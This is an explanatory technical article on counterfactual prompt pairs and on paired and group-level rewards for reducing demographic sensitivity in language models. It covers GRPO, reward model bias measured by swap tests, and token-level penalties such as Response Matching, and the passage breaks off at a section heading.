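# Paired and group-level rewards for reducing demographic sensitivity in language models

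## What is a counterfactual prompt pair, and how does policy-gradient training use rewards?

A counterfactual prompt pair is two requests to a language model that are identical except for a personal characteristic they mention, such as the race or gender of the person asking. Researchers first used matched texts like these to test software for bias. If the output reliably changes when only the characteristic changes, the software is responding to the characteristic. More recently, researchers have begun to use such pairs in reinforcement learning, the stage of a model's development in which the model writes answers, a second program scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This training ordinarily compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. A paired reward also compares answers across the two versions of the prompt, and a group-level reward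 extends the comparison to whole demographic groups.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study done largely at Meta, prints one of its models' replies to two messages asking how to reach a long-term savings goal. The messages were identical except that one user mentioned being white and the other mentioned being Black. Both answers covered automatic transfers, retirement accounts and an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses. Only the white user was advised to collect an employer's matching contribution, clear high-interest debt and find a second source of income. The Black user was pointed to workshops at churches and Black-led nonprofits, advised to look for Black mentors, and given a lot of encouragement about discipline and commitment. The answers also made different factual claims. The first claimed that a survey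 had found no racial disparity in savings rates, while the second warned that Black Americans are underrepresented in retirement savings. Neither user had asked for anything that depended on race, and the model had already been trained with a penalty against such differences.

Race is the sensitive attribute here, a characteristic that should not change an answer unless the task calls for it. The two messages form a counterfactual pair, and each message, together with the answers the model samples for it, is one arm of the pair. If C is everything in the request except the attribute, a and a′ are the attribute's two values, and T is a template that combines C with one of those values, then the messages are x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′).

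### From a causal definition to a condition on text

The idea goes back to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), who in *Counterfactual Fairness* proposed a test for automated decisions such as loan approvals and insurance prices. A prediction is fair to an individual, on their definition, if it would have had the same distribution had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the attribute, X for everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction that would result if A were a. Counterfactual fairness then requires

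P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′. Both sides describe the same actual person, and only the imagined attribute differs. Equal averages for two populations would not satisfy the definition, which is about individuals.

An analyst needs a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else to compute the right-hand side. The analyst infers the person's hidden background factors from the record, sets the attribute to its other value, and works out what would have followed. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and tend to have accidents. Members of one race also tend to buy red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that deletes race from its data and sets prices by car colour will overcharge members of that race. Deleting the attribute is not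 enough, and in this example a linear model that includes both race and colour is fair.

Editing a prompt is much cruder than using a causal model. In the insurer's case, the causal model accounts for the fact that a driver of another race might have owned a car of another colour. Changing "white" to "Black" in the savings question changes one word and nothing about the asker's income, neighbourhood or family wealth. The test is easy to run because nobody has to agree on a causal model of race first. It is also narrower, because a model could respond the same way to both prompts and still serve Black savers badly because of some other cue in what they write.

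The definition needs a second adjustment before it fits a language model. A loan decision is a yes or a no, and two of them either match or don't. Open-ended answers almost never match, because a model that samples its words will phrase the same advice differently on two occasions, even for the same prompt. Names and pronouns may also differ for good reason. Demir and colleagues therefore compare what they call behaviour. They write H(Y) for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of an answer Y, and define counterfactual invariance as the requirement that, for every behaviour h,

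p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′).

The condition is about frequencies, so one answer to the Black user that mentions a church workshop proves little. The model fails the test if most answers in that arm mention one and hardly any in the other arm do. Nobody has a general formula for H, so an optimiser cannot work on this condition directly, and training has to use a measurable substitute.

### Penalties on classifiers

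Work on text classifiers had an easier target, because a classifier's output is already a number. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied programs that flag toxic comments. Their baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They made counterfactual comments by swapping identity words, and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

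λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the classifier's output before it is converted into a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On non-toxic comments, the average gap in predicted toxicity between a comment and its swapped copies fell from 0.140 to 0.007 at λ = 1. Overall performance barely changed, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method tested. But for identity words outside the 35 in the training list, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.084.

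Although the overall figure stayed steady, the penalised classifier also did worse on toxic comments. "That's so gay" is an insult because of its identity word, while "That's so straight" is not an insult. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals, and a penalty that forces the two scores together will get one of them wrong. At λ = 5, the penalised classifier misclassified 83 toxic comments that the baseline had classified correctly, and correctly classified 20 that the baseline had misclassified. One of the authors judged that 27 of the 83 comments, and none of the 20, had an asymmetric counterfactual.

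Language models raise the same difficulty in a broader form, and Demir and colleagues meet it by sorting pairs into three classes:

- An invariant pair is one whose two answers should agree, such as a request for cooking instructions from a Black or a white user.
- A dependent pair is one whose answers should differ, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers.
- An agnostic pair is one where either approach is acceptable, such as a request for advice before a blind date.

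The authors treat the savings question as invariant. A reasonable person could dispute that judgement, since some Black savers might well want the name of a Black-led lender. The authors describe their labels as contestable.

Word swaps help only when someone can write the swapped version. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied the case where a developer has ordinary data with the attribute recorded but no matched copies. They showed that what the developer should penalise depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Readers vote a product review "helpful" because of its text, so the text causes the label. A critic's star rating comes first and shapes the review, so the label causes the text. When the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links attribute and label, an invariant classifier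 must give the same distribution of predictions at every value of the attribute. When the label causes the text, the distribution must match only among texts that share a label. The two requirements generally conflict. When Veitch and colleagues imposed the first requirement on review data where the label causes the text, the classifier became more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

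Veitch and colleagues note that a developer who has both versions of a prompt can compare them directly and avoid this choice. The warning probably still applies to rewards computed over whole demographic groups, where individual prompts have no matched counterpart.

### Reward models and the prompt offset

An open-ended answer comes with no label, but in reinforcement learning it does come with a score. The score comes from a reward model, which is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns its output into a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. Developers train it on human choices. People see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability for that choice:

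P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual training loss, in which y⁺ is the answer people chose and y⁻ the one they rejected:

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

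This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the white user's question changes none of these differences, so the predicted choices and the loss stay the same. Training therefore leaves one constant per prompt undetermined, called the prompt offset. Some developers set it by convention, shifting the scores to average zero for every prompt.

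The offset is usually harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal model. When training maximises reward while penalising drift from a reference model, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding the same constant to r for every answer to a prompt multiplies all these values by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one.

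The offset matters when comparing scores across prompts, including the two prompts in a counterfactual pair. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored about 1,500 answers to 378 prompts and kept the top 30%. One of their reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is the one that Demir and colleagues use. When they subtracted an estimated prompt average from each of its scores, the ranking within every prompt stayed the same, but half of the selected answers changed and the selection's mean helpfulness fell by 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Some of the difference in level between prompts had evidently reflected real differences in quality. So if the white arm of the savings pair averages higher than the Black arm, the gap may reflect better advice, an arbitrary constant, or both, and the two averages alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

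### From scores to updates

The language model in training is the policy, and π(y | x) is its probability of writing answer y to prompt x. Its expected reward on the prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y | x) · r(x, y). The aim is to change the model's parameters so that this sum goes up. The reward model stays fixed, so only the probabilities move, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Hence

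∇ Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

This is the score-function identity. (Statisticians call ∇ log π the score, which is unrelated to the reward model's scores.) Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so policy-gradient methods, which are built on this identity, sample a few answers, score them, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. These methods don't need the derivative of the reward, so the reward can be any number, whether it comes from a human, a program or a formula that combines several scores. Researchers can therefore include a comparison between arms in the reward.

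Raw rewards make the estimate noisy. If all the answers to a prompt score between 11 and 16, each update pushes all of their probabilities up, and the useful information is in the small differences between scores. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline from each reward. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that subtracting a constant doesn't change the estimate on average, because probabilities always sum to one and the average of ∇ log π is therefore zero. The baseline must not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. A natural choice is the expected reward for the prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used method, trains a second network to estimate it, usually one about as large as the policy.

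*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, 64 in that paper and 16 in the Meta experiments. The reward model scores them all, and each answer's training signal is its standardised reward:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The optimiser then makes every token of an answer more or less likely, depending on the sign and size of Aᵢ. To keep updates moderate, the training objective limits the gain from changing a token's probability in one round and penalises drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* argues that this design suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, and the method uses only such comparisons.

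Suppose four answers to the Black user's savings question earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87. Adding ten to each reward raises the mean to 13 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

| Answer | Reward | Reward plus 10 | Distance from the mean, either way | GRPO signal, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 11 | −2 | −1.07 |
| Second | 2 | 12 | −1 | −0.53 |
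| Third | 3 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6 | 16 | +3 | +1.60 |

The mean rises by ten along with the rewards, but the spread stays at 1.87 and the last two columns do not change. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the normalized rewards unchanged, ignoring the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves this for the general case.

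Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the mean reward of all G answers is a proper baseline, because it is the same as subtracting the mean of the other G − 1, apart from a fixed factor of (G − 1)/G that the learning rate absorbs. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes what training optimises, and some variants of GRPO leave it out. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives a case in which seven of eight answers earn equal rewards and the eighth earns slightly more. After standardisation, the eighth gets a signal of +2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, however small the difference in reward. If a reward model gives a small bonus to answers that play on the user's race, and the answers differ in little else, GRPO will reinforce those answers as strongly as if the bonus were large.

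The "group" in GRPO's name is a response group, the set of answers sampled for one prompt. GRPO's formula does not refer to demographic groups, such as Black people and white people. The savings pair produces two response groups, one per arm, and GRPO standardises the rewards within each group separately.

Zhou and colleagues give a rewriting of the update that makes the consequence plain. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is the average, over all pairs of answers in the response group, of

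½ · (∇ log π(yᵢ | x) − ∇ log π(yⱼ | x)) · (rᵢ − rⱼ).

GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it never compares an answer for the Black user with an answer for the white user. If the Black user's answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the white user's earn 11, 12, 13 and 16, the two sets receive identical training signals. The ten-point gap might be only a prompt offset, or the Black user might be getting much worse advice, but GRPO makes the same update in either case.

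## Why can ordinary reward training make answers depend more on demographics?

GRPO throws away the gap in level between two prompts, but it keeps any difference in how the reward model ranks answers under each of them. A word like "Black" or "female" can change that ranking. To see what follows, split the reward model's score into three parts:

r(x, y) = c(x) + q(y) + m(x, y)

Here c(x) is the part of the reward that every answer to prompt x receives, including the prompt offset. The term q(y) is the part that answer y receives under either version of the prompt, and m(x, y) is the amount added or subtracted under this particular version. GRPO removes c(x) but keeps the other two parts. Training on q(y) shifts the answers to both versions in the same direction, while training on m(x, y) pushes them apart.

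Demir and colleagues give the example of a reward model that prefers warm answers under one group's prompt and plain lists under the other's. Suppose the language model starts out treating women and men alike, and writes two warm answers and two lists for each. Under the woman's prompt, the warm answers score 6 and the lists 4. Under the man's prompt, the warm answers score 14 and the lists 16. The man's answers average ten points more, but this doesn't affect the update because scores are standardised within each prompt. The standardised signals are +1 for warm answers and −1 for lists under the woman's prompt, and the reverse under the man's. Training therefore makes warm answers more common for women and lists more common for men, and nothing in the objective penalises the growing difference.

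### The swap test

Demir and colleagues tested whether their own reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranks answers this way. For each prompt in their 1,737 invariant pairs, they sampled 16 answers from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The reward model scored each answer twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other prompt in the pair. The test used only answers with no demographic words to swap, so the answer text was identical both times. This removes q(y) from the comparison, and any difference between the two scores must come from the prompt.

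On average, the same answer scored 0.243 points higher when the prompt said the user was white rather than Black, and 0.236 points higher when it said male rather than female. The score was higher for white users in 69.0% of the race comparisons and for male users in 73.8% of the gender comparisons.

These averages would not affect GRPO if every answer gained the same amount, but the gain depends on the answer. Answers written for the white prompt gained 0.331 from being scored under it rather than under the Black prompt, while answers written for the Black prompt gained 0.153 from the same change. Half the sum of these figures, 0.242, is a constant preference for the white prompt. Demir and colleagues call half the difference, 0.089, the own-prompt bonus, meaning the extra credit an answer receives under the prompt that produced it.

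| | Race: white minus Black | Gender: male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Answers written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Constant preference (half the sum) | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Own-prompt bonus (half the difference) | 0.089 | 0.146 |

The constant preference is almost the same for race and gender, but the bonus is considerably larger for gender. Because of the bonus, a typical answer written for the white user outscores a typical answer written for the Black user by 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178 points more under the white prompt than under the Black prompt. For gender, the difference is 0.291. GRPO trains on score differences like these, so under each prompt it pushes the model towards the kind of answer it already tends to produce there.

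A reward lead of 0.178 points has a small effect under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the probability that an answer is preferred from 50% to 54%. But training repeats this effect over hundreds of updates, and GRPO's standardisation can magnify it. Demir and colleagues found that bias grew under plain GRPO.

The test covers one reward model and reports no margins of error. It also excludes every answer that mentions the user's race or gender in words the researchers could swap. Tailoring would be easiest to see in those answers, so the bonus across all answers could well be larger. The bonus may simply arise because a useful reward model has to give higher scores to answers that suit the prompt. But this model apparently does so even when the answers suit only a word that should make no difference.

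### Sensitivity in other reward models

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects with a different design. The researchers attached short statements such as "I am a woman." to the answers rather than to the prompts. They trained reward models on public preference data, including legal questions on Reddit, where upvotes stood in for human choices. They gave each reward model two copies of one answer that differed only in the opening statement. On the legal questions, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B chose the copy with "I am a woman." over the copy with no statement 98.8% of the time, and over "I am a man." about 90% of the time. It chose "I am black." over "I am white." about 79% of the time.

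The statements could also outweigh the quality of the answer. Without them, this reward model agreed with the human choice in 79% of cases. Agreement fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer opened with "I am a woman" and rose by 9 when only the better answer did. On questions about human resources, agreement fell to 47%, below chance, when the better answer opened with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman".

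The Reddit-trained models favoured women and Black people, whereas Skywork gave higher scores to male and white prompts. These results are compatible because Kumar and colleagues' statements describe the person answering, while the prompts in the swap test describe the person asking. The direction of the bias also depends on the data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference dataset, whose answers are machine-written, tended to score answers with no such statement highest, and usually scored "white" above "black". The underlying language models had different preferences before training on the Reddit data and similar ones afterwards, so Kumar and colleagues attributed most of the bias to the preference data.

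A bonus for opening with "I am a woman." belongs mainly to q(y). GRPO would reinforce the opening because the bonus makes answers to the same prompt score differently, but it would do so for male and female askers alike. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports a preference in image generation that also belongs mainly to q(y). Among matched pictures for one prompt, reward models ranked white subjects higher, even when the prompt was a word like "dishonest". Both results show that reward scores depend strongly on demographic content, but they don't isolate the part of the score that makes answers differ between the two arms.

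Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) did not use matched prompts in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* because, they argue, different groups of people ask different questions. They compared academic fields, which they treated as occupations. They collected 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, turned each title into a request for an abstract, and had eight reward models score the real abstract as the answer. If expert abstracts are equally good in every field, a fair reward model should give each field the same average score. But in every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

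This is hard to interpret because each field has its own prompts. A higher average for physics than for economics may reflect the prompt offset, an arbitrary constant that GRPO would discard. Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, but this depends on the measure. They use the gap as a percentage of a model's average score, which was smallest for the two models at the top of a leading benchmark (about 10% and 12%, against 263% for the worst). Reward scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores would change that percentage without changing any of the model's choices. Adding a constant would not change the F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them. On that measure, the top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, was the second least fair of the eight.

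*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models* (Song, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports that bias in a reward model can carry over into a small language model, Phi-1.5, during training. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt could not, on average, cause this, so the bias presumably carried over through how the reward model ranked the answers.

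### Bias before and after training

If own-prompt bonuses were large and common, bias should rise whenever developers train on preferences or rewards. The measurements are more mixed than that.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed more than 780 saved versions of language models. They measured how often each version gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a counter-stereotyped one. In one model, OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Overall bias then stayed fairly level through everything that followed:

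- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model;
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which pays for answers that a program can check.

Smaller shifts went in both directions. In three model families, the preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly after post-training (all stages after pre-training). The preference for occupational stereotypes rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These results provide evidence about stereotypes but little about the swap-test mechanism. Comparing ready-made sentences would not reveal that a model had started giving women and men different advice, and a program that checks answers would not be expected to give an own-prompt bonus.

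Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, come closer, because one of their methods is closely related to GRPO. It samples four answers per prompt and scores them with a reward model. They measured which personality traits Llama 3 8B associated with tweets in African American English and with equivalent tweets in standard English. Neither this method nor two that learn directly from preference data changed these associations much. Associations with explicitly named racial groups were easier to change. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a similar split in two small Llama 3.2 models, where explicit bias declined during alignment training and implicit bias stayed about the same. So general-purpose training can reduce bias, at least the kind a model expresses openly.

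Post-training has less consistent effects on hiring decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training by asking them to choose between two job applicants, varying the name and graduation year on one application. Gemma 3's disadvantage for Black applicants shrank from 7.1 points to 0.2, and Granite 4 went from a 6.5-point disadvantage to a 1-point advantage. Across the other eight models, the average change for race was close to zero. Nemotron Nano 3's preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. The change for age was more consistent, with eight of the ten models becoming less favourable to older applicants. Results from intermediate versions of OLMo suggest that supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward model, is the likely cause.

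In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), the outside study most like the Meta experiments, post-training did make open-ended answers to matched prompts diverge. The researchers had OLMo 3 7B write stories about workers whose profiles differed only in gender, and repeated this after each stage of post-training. Stories about men became more varied in content than the base model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied than the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, and not significantly more varied after the two later stages.

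When the profile left gender out, the model became more likely after each training stage to assume that the worker was a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The base model needed a different prompt, which may explain part of the first increase but not the later ones. Still, most of the change came before any training on preferences or rewards, and the final stage again used checkable tasks.

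*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports a clearer increase. Of the methods it compares for training models to reason, GRPO-style training increased stereotyping the most. The rewards were for things like correctness and format, so the increase probably didn't come from a reward model that scores answers differently for women and men. Training that rewards only good reasoning may weaken the effects of earlier safety training.

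The results are more consistent when researchers control what the training favours. In *BA-DPO* (2026), the starting model signed its answers with names from each demographic group equally often, and the researchers planted preferences for some groups' names in the training data. After DPO, every model tested showed the planted bias in every setting. DPO can also reduce bias, as it did in all three models tested in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), which used 8,000 dialogues where the preferred answer was the less gender-biased one. *BiasGRPO* (2026) used GRPO with a reward that targeted bias directly, and produced lower bias and toxicity scores than DPO or Proximal Policy Optimization.

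That kind of reward still scores each answer on its own, as Demir and colleagues point out. If a woman and a man ask the same question and get different advice, and neither answer is offensive by itself, the reward does not penalise the difference.

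## What can a reward compare across the two versions of a prompt?

A reward can penalise the difference between a woman's advice and a man's only if it depends on both. The most general way to arrange this is to sample an answer from each arm, compute a cost for the two answers together, and train the model to make costly combinations rarer. Write y for an answer to prompt x, y′ for an answer to prompt x′, and d(y, y′) for the cost. Training should reduce the average cost

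L = Σ Σ π(y | x) · π(y′ | x′) · d(y, y′),

where the sums run over all possible answers to each prompt. The model writes the two answers separately, so the probability of getting both is a product. Differentiating a product gives one term for each factor, and applying the score-function identity to both terms gives

∇L = E[ ( ∇ log π(y | x) + ∇ log π(y′ | x′) ) · d(y, y′) ].

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives a gradient of this form, but uses it to make a model's descriptions of its own behaviour match what it does. Both answers receive the same penalty. The penalty doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be anything a program can compute from two texts.

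Pres and colleagues also describe one-sided versions that keep only one of the two gradient terms. In the savings example, a developer could keep only the term for the Black user's answers, which would then move towards the white user's answers. This makes sense only if the developer has a reason to treat one user's answers as the standard. With both terms, both sets of answers can move, and they can converge on any answer.

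A single pair of answers gives a noisy estimate, and GRPO already samples several answers per prompt. With 16 answers to each version, there are 256 pairs to compare. Pres and colleagues reduce this number by comparing each answer only with the model's most probable answer to the other version, though they note that averaging over all pairs would better reflect the full range of answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) averages over all pairs, but for paraphrased questions rather than demographics. Each answer's reward is its mean similarity to the answers sampled for the other paraphrases. Five paraphrases with six answers each require 720 comparisons per question, so the researchers also tested a version that needs less computation because it compares each answer with a small random sample of the others.

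A less obvious weakness of the recipe is that it penalises variety within each arm as well as difference between the arms. Suppose the penalty is 1 when exactly one of the two answers mentions an employer's matching contribution, and 0 otherwise. If a model mentions it half the time in both arms, it treats the arms alike, but two independently sampled answers still disagree half the time, so the average penalty is 0.5. If a second model mentions it 90% of the time in one arm and 70% in the other, the average penalty is only 0.34. Training on this penalty would favour the second model, although it treats the two users differently. Subtracting the average penalty between two answers from the same arm corrects this. With mention rates p and p′, the remainder is (p − p′)², which is zero for the first model and 0.04 for the second.

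### Statistics of the text

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare how much information the two answers contain. Their measure is Shannon entropy, which is high when a text uses many different symbols about equally often:

H(y) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the text made up of symbol v. A text that uses four symbols equally often has an entropy of two bits, and a text that repeats one symbol has an entropy of zero. The cost of a pair is the entropy gap, |H(y) − H(y′)|. The full reward combines two scores, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

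R = α · H_norm + β · F_norm, with α + β = 1

H_norm is the answer's entropy, rescaled by the lowest and highest values in the batch. F_norm is one minus the ratio of the entropy gap to the largest gap, averaged over the pairs being compared. The reward includes H_norm because a model could otherwise close the gap by giving everyone equally thin answers.

The second term can affect training only if it differs between answers in the same response group. A single stability score shared by all the answers would cancel, just as a prompt offset does, so each answer needs its own gap, measured against one or more answers from the other arm.

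The questions came from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025). They had collected 434 real questions from Reddit, Quora and the finance site MarketWatch, and edited each to make a male and a female version. For the training experiment, they used the questions about jobs and investments. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, for 250 steps, with three answers to the male prompt and three to the female prompt in each batch. They then compared the trained model with the original on questions held out from training.

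| | Mean entropy, male prompts | Mean entropy, female prompts | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, before training | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs, after training | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments, before training | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments, after training | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

Both gaps shrank, but there may have been little to correct. The paper calls the original model's gap significant, though neither category reaches the usual 5% threshold. Of the 51 questions with printed results, 3 showed a significant difference between the two genders' answers before training and 2 did after, about as many as chance alone would produce. The answers to one question did change a lot. When a single parent asked how to make a quick $45, the answers' mean entropy was 4.19 in the male version and 4.36 in the female version before training, and 4.64 and 4.68 afterwards. The experiment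 had no comparison run trained on the entropy term alone, so it can't show that the stability term narrowed the gaps.

A larger problem is that two answers can have equal entropy but give opposite advice. "Apply for the senior post, not the junior one" and "Apply for the junior post, not the senior one" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy whether it is computed over words, as the earlier paper defines it, or over characters, as in the paper's published algorithm. A model that gave the first sentence to men and the second to women would get a perfect stability score.

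Earlier results from the same researchers contain less artificial cases. When Llama 3 8B answered the job questions, the entropy gap between the male and female versions was far from significant (p = 0.60). But a judge model, GPT-4o, rated the man's answer more informative in 70.5% of pairs and the woman's in 25.6%. The 70.5% is probably inflated, because the man's answer always came first and judge models can favour whichever text they read first. The differences in content are harder to dismiss. In the job answers, Llama 3 quoted higher median salary ranges to men. The investment answers very often advised women to consult a professional, and they made assumptions about hard times when a single mother asked a question but not when a single father asked the same one.

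Other text statistics depend more closely on content. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* uses BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. This would catch a missing piece of advice, but it also penalises rewording. Before the paper's training, Llama 3.1 8B answered paraphrased questions from ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations. Its answers to different paraphrases scored 15.1 out of 100 on BLEU, even with the same source documents supplied each time. A judge model that checked whether the answers gave the same information scored them 74.2, so most of what BLEU counts as inconsistency in long answers is apparently a difference in wording.

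In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) detect differences with a measure that tolerates rewording better, but they don't use it to train a model. They ask for five film recommendations after conversations with and without cues to the user's identity. They look up the plot summaries, convert each set into a vector that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the vectors. Two lists of similar films are close together even if they share no titles. The distance gives the size of a shift but not its direction, so they separately count how many of the films match a stereotype. Using the distance as a training penalty would also require a reliable way to turn free-form advice into vectors, which is harder than looking up five plots.

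### Next-word probabilities

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one. Instead of comparing finished texts, a developer can compare these probabilities directly. Demir and colleagues call their version Response Matching. They sample an answer y from either arm, feed it to the model under both prompts, and compare the two next-token distributions at every position. If q_t is the distribution at position t under prompt x and q_t′ the distribution under x′, the training loss becomes

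L_match = L_GRPO + λ · E[ (1/|y|) Σ D_JS(q_t, q_t′) ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, the sum runs over its positions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Demir and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 after a preliminary search. D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from their midpoint m = ½(q + q′):

D_JS(q, q′) = ½ Σ q(w) log( q(w) / m(w) ) + ½ Σ q′(w) log( q′(w) / m(w) )

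The sums run over all tokens w. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when they have no token in common.

Unlike the two-sample recipe, Response Matching compares the model's distributions after the same partial answer, changing only the prompt. It therefore doesn't need a second answer and avoids the sampling noise that made identical arms look different in the employer-contribution example. The optimiser can differentiate the divergence directly because it is a function of the model's probabilities, and Response Matching adds it to the loss rather than the reward.

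The drawback is that the penalty treats all differences in wording alike. Suppose an answer has reached the words "The patient should call", and the next word is "her" 99% of the time under the female prompt and "his" 99% of the time under the male prompt, with the other pronoun taking the remaining 1%. The divergence at this position is 0.637, close to the maximum, even though nobody objects to the difference. Suppose that at another position the model chooses between two words, and picks the one that begins advice about pay 60% of the time under the male prompt and 40% under the female prompt. Training should remove this kind of difference, but its divergence is 0.020, about a thirtieth of the pronoun's. Response Matching would penalize the pronoun difference far more, and the model could respond by avoiding pronouns or using the wrong ones. Demir and colleagues therefore regard the penalty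 as stricter than counterfactual invariance, which allows names and pronouns to differ.

The problem is smaller when a researcher controls which word comes next. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, build sets of prompts that differ only in a demographic term and fine-tune the model to give the same next-word distribution after each. They use no reward model. For n prompts with distributions p₁ to pₙ, the loss is

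L = (1/n) Σ KL( pᵢ ‖ p̄ ),

where p̄ is the average of the n distributions and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same kind of sum that appears in each half of D_JS. With two prompts, this is exactly the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In one of their examples, a prompt describes a young woman who is often in a hospital and stops just before her job. The next word is "doctor" or "nurse", so the comparison falls where the stereotype would show. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, the ideal score is 50. Training brought Llama 2 from 60.3 to 54.1 for gender and from 67.6 to 55.6 for race. A free-form answer has no such chosen position. The penalty applies at every token, and most tokens carry no stereotype at all.

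Averaging over tokens can also hide large differences in long answers. The two savings answers quoted at the start of the first section came from a model trained with Response Matching, and their reported next-token divergence was 0.005. In a 500-token answer, an average that small could still include three positions where the prompts lead to completely different words. One different word may be enough to start a new line of advice. Each answer then builds on its own earlier text, but the penalty only compares the two prompts when they are followed by the same text.

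### One answer scored under both prompts

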